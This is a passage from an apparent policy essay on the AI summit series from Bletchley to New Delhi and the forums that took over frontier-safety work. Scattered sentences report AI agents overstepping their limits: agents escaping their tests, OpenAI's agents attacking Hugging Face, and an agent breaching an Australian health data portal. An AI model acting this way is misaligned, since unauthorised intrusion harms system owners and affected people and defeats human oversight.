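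The way the series chooses its hosts probably adds to the effect. By custom the current host helps choose the next one, so Switzerland needed India's approval, and it knew that other countries were interested. It co-chaired one of India's working groups, organised a joint event at Davos and budgeted for a stand in New Delhi. A candidate in that position has little reason to tell the current host that its summit is missing something important. The Swiss papers don't say that this affected the choice of themes, and India had long since given its approval when Rösti announced them in July.

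Disagreement about the evidence also makes it easier for summits to say little about risk. Hassabis told the Dublin meeting that even the scientists working on AI have no complete consensus on "what exactly the risks are and how big they are", according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). In September, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI had criticised apocalyptic language about the technology after a former Anthropic employee said developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A summit host who hears only that experts disagree may decide to wait until they agree. But by autumn 2026 nobody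 disputed that agents had escaped their tests, and governments could have agreed on incident reporting while experts still argued about how much worse it could get.

As AI models become more capable, the evidence of risk grows, but so does the competition that discourages companies and governments from acting on it. A model that can find weaknesses in hardened software is dangerous, but companies and governments also want it before their rivals have it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that global competition was so intense that companies were not spending enough time and resources on testing their models. Governments that want the companies' investment face the same pressure. At the Dublin meeting, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned that safety rules had to be balanced against the pace of innovation. Rösti had made much the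 same argument in Bern.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, took a different view from hers. He asked for new safety laws and mandatory incident reporting, and said there were more safety rules for a carton of milk than for AI. Critics may suspect his motives, but his position shows that a host could court companies and still discuss severe risk. Andrey has gone further and presents testing as a Swiss industry. He wants the country's national test institute for cybersecurity to become an independent examiner of AI models, because developers now largely check their own. He also wants governments to negotiate rules for the largest AI risks in Geneva, as they negotiate banking rules in Basel.

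## 2024 to 2026: where frontier-safety work went

As severe risk dropped out of the summit declarations, other bodies took up parts of the subject. By December 2026 a network of government institutes was comparing ways to test models, the European Union could fine developers, and the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. People untroubled by the change in the summits could cite these developments as evidence that frontier-safety work had only moved elsewhere.

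That claim can be checked against the tasks governments set themselves at Bletchley and Seoul. They wanted a shared review of the science, common ways of testing models, thresholds for severe risk, and some check on whether companies kept their promises. Britain had also made a point of inviting China. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the annex on cooperation between institutes, adds the monitoring of "AI harms and safety incidents". Leaders wrote only that their next steps "may include" such things, so they had not committed to the list.

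### The network of institutes

Britain, the United States and Japan set up the first three AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces all three to British preparations for the Bletchley summit. None has regulatory powers.

The institutes formed their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a Canadian government copy of the mission statement, lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the idea at Seoul but did not join in their own right, while Kenya joined without having been among the leaders there. China was absent. It had its own "AI Safety Network", but Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese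 government had little involvement in it. That gave the others a technical reason to leave China out, although they would probably have done so for political reasons anyway.

At the San Francisco meeting, the members reported their first joint test, on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, not weapons or loss of control. Because the model was open, they didn't need its developer's permission. They wanted to find out whether laboratories in different countries get the same result from the same test, which they have to know before they can rely on each other's findings. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents and included cybersecurity.

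In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasized the removal of "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as before, so the United States had not left under the Trump administration.

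The reasons the network gives for its work have changed as well. In 2024 the institutes wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published ahead of the New Delhi summit, the stated purpose was to build trust and "support confident adoption". Governments at the summits had made the same shift. The work itself changed less, and none of it binds developers or member governments. The members published what they agreed on about how to evaluate models and the questions they could not yet answer. They also wrote a best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to a meeting in Seoul.

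### Rules that bind developers

The European Union has gone furthest in turning the Seoul promises into law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office, which Araujo and colleagues compare with the institutes, has an AI safety unit and represents the EU in the network, but it also regulates.

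A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duties. A developer that signs it always has to examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then sets the level of each risk it would not accept, tests its model against that level and sends its reasoning to the AI Office. Companies had promised something similar at Seoul, but they chose how much detail to publish, and no official was responsible for reading what they published.

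OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had made the Seoul commitments, refused to sign, but it still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The omnibus delayed other parts of the Act but left these powers in place. No other forum described here has comparable powers. The Commission's are only a few months old, and it is not yet clear whether it would use the strongest of them against an American company while the Trump administration objects to foreign regulation of American technology.

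Two American states have narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to follow what they publish, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Both laws make a voluntary commitment from the Seoul summit compulsory for the largest developers, many of which are based in California. Neither law specifies what level of risk is unacceptable.

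### Forums for talking

The G7's scheme relies on public disclosure. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they apply the G7's voluntary 2023 code. The companies describe their own testing and risk management, and the OECD publishes their answers. An investor or journalist can compare the answers, but nobody scores them. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

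UN Resolution 79/325 created an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to DFRLab. The panel reviews evidence, taking over part of the job that governments gave Yoshua Bengio's report at Bletchley. Governments first met for the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) covered their debate alongside a much larger UN technology fair, which set a visitor record that week.

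Before the Geneva meeting, DFRLab hoped the panel would propose safety frameworks and benchmarks for national regulators to adopt. It also said it was unsettled whether any resulting norms would be voluntary, binding or a mixture. The mandate covers only non-military AI. China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The US has rejected that role for the UN, so its UN membership matters little here. China has also built its own track, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

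### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but did not hold a second round of talks. The two governments agreed on a new dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026. Both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of its kind under Trump.

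The sources disagree about when the dialogue began. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also places the first round just before the leaders' summit in Washington. Yeni Şafak calls the November round the first. The sources probably differ because the dialogue got its formal name only at that summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that promised the "next" meeting by November.

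Bessent's list of possible topics resembles what ministers wrote at Seoul. He named autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides were also to share methods for testing models. UDN reported that the next round would be on 27 November. It is unclear whether the officials met that day, and no agreed text seems to have followed.

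The incident channel needs the most work. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested as one trigger an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, so the choice between them determines whether the channel is used every few months or almost never.

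Triolo also thought each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, the clearest reporting duties are in state laws, because the White House's September accord is voluntary. The federal government could therefore promise China incident information that it has no general right to demand from its own developers.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in Shenzhen in November that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Two years earlier, the White House had put in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to keep control over the decision to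 use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader, but Bessent's is the only public account of it.

Trump has given little personal backing to any of this. In early October, a week after the dialogue was announced, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, at a regional summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation.

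### Which tasks have a home

The table shows each forum's public role in the tasks from Bletchley and Seoul. A dash means the forum has no public role.

| Task | Network of institutes | EU | G7 and OECD scheme | UN panel and Dialogue | US–China dialogue | California and New York | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the science | Testing methods only | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
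| Testing models with shared methods | Yes | Commission may test | – | – | Methods to be shared | – | Yes, without China so far |
| Checking companies' promises | – | Yes, by law | Companies report on themselves | – | – | Yes, by law | In part |
| Agreeing severe-risk thresholds between governments | – | – | – | – | – | – | **None** |
| Monitoring incidents and warning others | Listed as a possible step in 2024 | Developers must tell the Commission | – | – | Channel agreed, no trigger yet | Developers must tell the state | In part |
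| Talks on severe risk that join Washington, Beijing and the developers | – | – | – | Open to both governments, but Washington rejects it | Governments only | – | **None** |

At Seoul, ministers wanted governments to agree on the point at which a danger becomes severe. No forum has taken that up, so the row on thresholds has dashes. European and Californian rules do use computing-power thresholds to decide which developers have duties, and the European code requires each signatory to name the risk it would refuse to accept. The parliamentary motions on the Geneva summit may lead to governments discussing a shared threshold there in 2027.

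### Specialisation

One reading of the table is that technical and legal work left the summits because they no longer suited it. This fits Araujo and colleagues' argument that AI affects every sector and existing agencies can handle most of its effects, but the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them. A standing network with a coordinator can repeat a test until ten laboratories agree on the method, which a summit that changes host and theme each time can't do.

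The legal work also benefited from moving out of the summits. No host ever asked for a binding agreement, and promises like those companies made at Seoul become enforceable only when a legislature writes them into law. The European code and the Californian statute are stronger than anything the summits could have produced, and neither depends on a later host's view of frontier safety.

Thresholds are a problem for this reading. Scientists can measure how much a model helps a novice with a virus, but deciding how much help is too much is a political judgement, because it means weighing danger to the public against the benefits of the product. The institutes have no mandate to make that judgement, and the companies have an interest in the answer. Ministers were needed to set the thresholds, but this was the one subject on which they stopped work.

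Politics still affected the specialists after they left the summits. The network dropped "safety" from its name ten weeks before the New Delhi summit. Araujo and colleagues had predicted in October 2024 that a second wave of institutes, starting with France's, might put more weight on innovation and might therefore appeal to developing countries. The institutes in London and Washington kept their work on weapons and gave up other subjects. Both the prediction and the renamings suggest that the institutes' remit depends on the government in power almost as much as a summit's does.

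### Dispersal

On the second reading, the Bletchley summit brought all the essential participants together, and governments then scattered the work among forums that each lack at least one of them. The network includes the United States but not China. The EU can compel developers, but its officials can't speak for the United States or China. Those two governments talk to each other without the companies that build the models. Both are in the UN, but one of them doesn't want to deal with the subject there.

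The Bletchley summit brought everyone together for two days but bound nobody, and China was missing from both Seoul texts six months later. Losing that kind of meeting mattered little. On severe risk, the dialogue with Beijing has already gone further than China's part in the summits did, since the agreed channel at least has a purpose and someone in charge on each side.

The drawbacks of dispersal are clearer in particular cases. In 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Australia belongs to the network of institutes, but the network's public work is on evaluation methods, and Australia has no part in the US–China channel. OpenAI might have owed California a report, and Australia could have contacted the US government directly. But none of the six is set up to handle an incident with the developer in one country and the damage in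 another, though incidents of this kind were a reason for having an international forum.

Coverage of Chinese developers is another gap. DeepSeek trained V3 with too little computing power to reach the threshold in either the Californian or the European law. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but unless it does, a company like DeepSeek may not have to tell any of these bodies whether its model helps people make weapons. OpenAI or Anthropic, by contrast, may have to report to European and Californian regulators while volunteering similar information to the OECD and the British institute.

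The political work is therefore better described as dispersed, and the testing and legal work as specialised. Triolo suggested a way to connect them, in which the staff who handle US–China notifications could work through existing safety institutions, whose scientists could tell a dangerous incident from a trivial one. China would need an institute with real government backing, and the two governments would have to trust each other with details of models that both treat as strategic assets. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

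### Whether the move came first

If governments dropped frontier safety from the summits because other bodies had taken it over, those bodies should be older than the change.

| Forum | Agreed | First met or took effect |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code and OECD reporting | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | December 2023 | August 2025 |
| Network of institutes | May 2024 | November 2024 |
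| UN panel and Dialogue | September 2024 | July 2026 |
| California's law | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| US–China dialogue under Trump | May 2026 | September 2026 |

France had dropped "safety" from its summit's name by 21 May 2024, the day leaders at Seoul first proposed the network. The institutes were then a few months old, and the European duties were more than a year away. French officials could expect specialists to take over the testing, but none is on record giving this as the reason for leaving out severe risk. Araujo and colleagues, writing that autumn, attributed the renaming to France's priority for innovation.

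The draft that omits severe risk is dated 30 January 2025. By then the network had met once, and nobody had taken responsibility for the thresholds. A host handing over work would also normally name the recipient. The Seoul leaders named the institutes, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration names them.

The later forums took up frontier safety for their own reasons. Californian legislators had been working on a frontier bill since February 2024, and the governor vetoed the first version that September, five months before the Paris summit. Washington and Beijing returned to the subject because of misuse and, by the autumn of 2026, runaway agents. The summits' shift away from safety therefore did not cause most of the work to move to other forums, nor was it caused by that move. The new bodies probably did make it easier for governments to stay silent about severe risk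 at the summits. By February 2026 a government worried about such risk could work through a network and a European regulator, so it had less reason to hold up India's declaration over a missing paragraph.

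## Lost ambition or wider legitimacy

A week before the New Delhi summit, Transformer wrote that the series had strayed from its original purpose and that few people expected much progress on governing AI. Afterwards, Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) treated the same change as an advance. The newspaper argued that the obstacles to AI in much of the world are practical, such as the cost of computing power, unreliable internet and a lack of trained workers, and that the declaration put them at the centre of global AI governance for the first time.

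The two publications applied different standards, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called input and output legitimacy. Rulers have input legitimacy when they respond to the preferences of the people they govern, and output legitimacy when their policies solve those people's common problems. People who think the summits lost ambition mostly judge by output, while those who welcome the wider membership mostly judge by input. Scharpf thought input legitimacy was weak beyond the nation state, where the institutions that make leaders depend on voters are missing. A summit has input legitimacy only through the governments that attend, which differ greatly in how well they represent their citizens.

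### What the early promises were worth

Velasco and colleagues credited the first two summits with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, safety commitments from AI companies, the scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and the first national safety institutes. They also thought that the summits had strengthened AI companies' safety teams and that the EU's code of practice had built on the companies' commitments. Organisers of the earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, so a generous assessment is unsurprising.

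Some of this might have happened without the summits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states keep most of their treaties partly because they choose treaties that are easy to keep, just as a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces.

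By that measure the early summits achieved something, but less than the memo's list suggests. Ritchie and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when companies promised at Seoul to write them, so the promise changed little for those three. Most of the other thirteen signatories had more to do, and several still had no published framework after the New Delhi summit. Britain could have turned its existing taskforce into an institute without holding a summit. The scientific report is the clearest gain, because it relied on backing from governments that Bletchley had brought together.

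The promise to define severe-risk thresholds would have required the largest change to existing policy, and governments let it lapse. The New Delhi text requires so little that the governments that endorsed it are in no danger of breaking it.

Some of the sharpest criticism of that text came from the countries it was meant to benefit. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) welcomes the wider group of signatories but calls the commitments "operationally thin". The institute complains that the declaration offers little on how to close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and capital that keep poorer countries from using AI. It also regrets that the summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had produced a coalition on environmental sustainability with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments.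 This last criticism is slightly harsh, since about twenty countries joined each of several voluntary initiatives in New Delhi.

Writing in The Wire (2026), the Indian researcher Ajey Lele found no plan for funding, deadlines or monitoring in the declaration. He also listed risks it leaves out, including biased algorithms, misuse of surveillance, autonomous weapons and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Lele saw the case for a voluntary text, because an early push for binding rules might drive the major players away, but he thought India could at least have started a debate about such rules.

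So the New Delhi declaration does poorly on output even for access and skills, the subjects its supporters chose. The promises an outsider could check came mostly from companies. The Wire reported, for example, that Microsoft was committed to investing $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Governments gave no comparable figure or date in the declaration.

An unnamed expert on international governance told Transformer that keeping the series going mattered more than any single result, because governments would be glad to have it if something bad happened "come 2029 or whatever". Within five months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the next summit was almost a year away. The governments that reacted first used the United Nations and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. A forum that meets once a year or less is of limited use in an emergency, whoever belongs to it.

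### Who endorsed the texts

The New Delhi declaration has more signatories than any earlier summit declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs lists 90 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the days after the declaration was published, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so more than a quarter of them had not endorsed the text when it came out. Some may have been waiting for approval at home, as the three late signatories probably were.

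The table shows how many African countries endorsed each text. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members (28%) but had very few of the signatories at Bletchley, so it is a useful test of whether the summits became more representative.

| Text | Countries endorsing | African countries | African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3 | 11% |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 | 7 | 12% |
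| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 12 | 13% |

The number of African countries quadrupled, but their share of endorsing countries hardly changed. Nigeria, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is missing from the New Delhi list, as is South Africa. The number of EU member states rose from six at Bletchley to all 27, which accounts for about a third of the growth in endorsing countries. The summits became more representative, with new signatories such as Bolivia, Nepal, Senegal and Fiji, but less so than the headline totals suggest.

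The Hindustan Times also overstates the novelty of the New Delhi agenda. Research ICT Africa credits the Paris statement with recognising that wider access to AI was needed to reduce digital divides. The UN General Assembly had also adopted a resolution on helping developing countries close the gap in July 2024. India was, however, the first developing country to host one of these summits and write its main text. This matters more for input legitimacy than the number of signatures does, because the host controls the first draft.

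### The argument that larger groups agree on less

Critics of the wider membership rely on an idea from the study of treaties, that an agreement can be broad or deep but rarely both. Downs and colleagues raised it in 1996 as a possible reason to keep some treaties small, since a group that leaves out the states most likely to break a rule can set a stricter one and enforce it. They wrote that agreements with few members do tend to go deeper, but said of whether states really must choose between breadth and depth, "We do not know." In 1998 the same researchers claimed more firmly that agreements that start small tend to become deeper than those that start large.

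Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains their reasoning with an example of eleven countries that pollute the same body of water. Country 1 wants the least pollution and country 11 wants the most. The members of an agreement vote on one limit for all of them. Under majority voting, the country in the middle gets its preferred limit, because any stricter or looser proposal loses to it. If all eleven countries join, the one in the middle is country 6. If only countries 1 to 5 join, it is country 3, and the limit is stricter. The smaller group cooperates more deeply but gets no reduction from the other six.

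Gilligan traces this result to the assumption that every member must accept the same limit. Oddly, under this assumption countries 1 and 2 could pollute more than they wanted to and still comply. Many real treaties work differently. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did not require every state to emit the same amount, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change gave each member its own target.

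A simplified version of his model shows why different limits remove the conflict between breadth and depth. Suppose country *i* prefers to pollute at level *z* but actually pollutes at level *x*, and its loss is

$$L_i = (x_i - z_i)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2$$

The first term is a country's loss from giving up pollution it would like to produce, and the second is the harm it suffers from everyone else's. A country acting alone sets *x* equal to *z*. If *n* countries choose levels that minimize their combined loss, each cuts its pollution to *z*/*n*. With five members, each cuts to a fifth of what it would have chosen alone, and with eleven, to an eleventh. A cut by one country helps all the others, so each new member makes every cut more worthwhile.

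Countries in Gilligan's full model have to bargain and can refuse to join, so they may not reach this ideal. He still concludes that leaving states out does not make an agreement deeper, at least for the class of problems he models. He also says that only countries relevant to the problem should be counted. For example, only the states around the Black Sea need to join a treaty to clean it up.

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) raises a different objection, arguing that depth has several dimensions, such as how specific an agreement is, and that a simple choice between depth and participation is probably misleading. The Bletchley text, for example, was fairly specific about dangers but hardly specific about what governments would do about them.

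### Applying the argument to the summits

A summit declaration is more like the single pollution limit than the Kyoto Protocol, because everyone endorses the same words and any government can hold out for weaker ones. Adding members can therefore weaken a declaration, as Jessica Galissaire said of the Paris statement, but only if the newcomers are more reluctant than the governments already taking part.

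The new members probably weren't the main source of objections to language on frontier risk. Bhutan and Fiji have no frontier developers, so limits on the most capable models would have little direct effect on them. They might object if they believed Michael Kratsios's argument that safety rules slow the spread of AI to poorer countries, but no published document shows a new member asking to remove severe risk from a summit text. The strongest known objections came from the United States, which had been in the group since the Bletchley summit.

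The American and Chinese endorsements also count against a simple version of the argument. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to risk repeatedly, and the New Delhi one, which does not mention it. Their joint participation therefore does not by itself keep risk out of a text. American policy changed between the two declarations, but not because more countries took part.

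China signed neither main text at Seoul, but its absence does not appear to have made agreement easier, so the summit does not clearly support a preference for small groups. China had accepted the phrase "catastrophic harm" six months earlier, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' commitments, which Ritchie and colleagues count as the summit's most significant result.

India went some way towards Gilligan's solution with its separate voluntary frameworks. The same design would have allowed a framework on severe risk for the countries that wanted one. The leaders at Seoul had done something similar with their annex on safety institutes. A membership of ninety may explain why the common text is vague, but not why the optional documents had nothing on weapons or loss of control, since reluctant governments could have declined to join.

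### Who had a say in New Delhi

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The Indian Awaaz's *Bangladesh Joins as 89th Signatory to Landmark New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts New Delhi's attendance at more than 500,000. The New Delhi and Bletchley figures are not directly comparable, because India's total includes visitors to a public exhibition, while Bletchley's counts invited delegates. Still, New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation.

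Wider attendance did not bring much influence. Alanoca and Okolo report criticisms made by Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She welcomed the summit's openness but noted that civil-society organisations were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies attended. The dates also clashed with the Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day in a distant room.

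Campaigners had similar complaints. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), a coalition of digital-rights groups said the organisers had not meaningfully taken up recommendations from grassroots organisations, including duties of transparency and independent oversight. The declaration does not contain the word "transparency", which supports that part of their complaint. Amnesty International said the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop harmful uses of AI, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, said the event promised "little more than spectacle". Both organisations want binding law, so no voluntary declaration would have satisfied them.

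In 2023 trade unions and human-rights groups called Bletchley a closed event for technology companies. The later summit was far larger, but critics again thought company heads had the best access. Alanoca and Okolo describe a growing number of events outside the official programme for people interested in AI ethics and safety, such as the Global South AI Research Colloquium. These events let excluded groups meet one another, but they do not make up for having no say in the declaration. Alanoca and Okolo also expect visas and high prices to keep participants without outside funding out of Geneva.

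The same question applies to governments. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a study of countries outside the rich West, says that inclusion should not mean asking them to "sign onto agreements after they have been drafted". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala did almost exactly that when they joined the New Delhi declaration after its publication. Other governments had more chance to influence it, especially those that co-chaired working groups, but the text was nearly final nine days before the leaders met. Nobody has published a record of which governments proposed changes or whether India accepted them. The evidence supports only the claim that a developing country set the agenda and about ninety governments and organisations agreed to it. It is unknown whether most of them helped to write it.

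### Poorer countries and frontier risk

Several researchers from poorer countries, particularly in Africa, reject the choice between safety and inclusion. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) argues that frontier models pose risks to every country, though not equally. It adds that the science of finding and reducing these risks is still young, so safety discussions need evidence and expertise from around the world. The paper sorts the dangers facing Africa by the categories of the International AI Safety Report.

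Similar work began soon after Bletchley. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) examined what Global South countries could contribute to governing AI that might cause a global catastrophe. Abungu also wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) with four other researchers. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) adds that African countries are more exposed to AI's harms and have little infrastructure or influence, and recommends stronger national and regional measures because global governance alone won't protect them.

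Iluobe and Selvan call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial" and suspect that belief in it has contributed to African governments' neglect of safety. They want those governments to join international safety forums now, because early choices about technology and its safeguards become hard to reverse, and countries that stay away will have to live with rules that others wrote.

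Their own findings also weaken this position by showing that governments rarely share it. The neglect is probably wider than the policies they studied suggest, because most African states have no AI strategy. Research ICT Africa wants a different safety agenda, focused on hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections, and complains that global discussions ignore these harms in favour of frontier risks. So even African researchers who call for more inclusive safety work are not always asking for work on loss of control.

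Yet broad participation and frontier safety were compatible on a smaller scale. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, which has the most detailed passage on severe risk of any summit text. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream safety discussions had not adequately included expertise from the Global South. She and partners in other countries, including Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio, used the New Delhi summit to launch a research network on AI safety.

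Lucia Velasco, the lead author of the Oxford memo on the summit series, doubts that everyone can discuss everything together. She asked Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss national-security matters with a country at the opposite end of AI development, and thought it made no sense to discuss a particular model's rogue behaviour with every government. Her objection is a good reason for keeping technical details within a small group but a weaker one for leaving severe risk out of a declaration, since governments can name a danger without revealing how anyone tests for it.

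Under the memo's two-track plan, countries would qualify for the core group by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their jurisdiction over leading developers or their regulations. The core group would choose hosts from among its own members. Velasco and colleagues concede that such a selective group would lose some perceived legitimacy. Most of the countries that *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* covers would then bear a risk without belonging to the group that discusses it.

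A version closer to Gilligan's would keep all the governments in one agreement but give them different duties. All of them could endorse a short passage on severe risk and promise to warn one another about serious incidents. Those with frontier developers would also commit to testing models and setting thresholds. A country like Kenya, which belongs to the network of safety institutes but has no leading developer, could help write the common passage and check whether the others kept their promises. The obstacle would be the countries with the developers, especially the United States, whose government has rejected international control of AI. A smaller core group would face the same obstacle, because it would have to include the United States.
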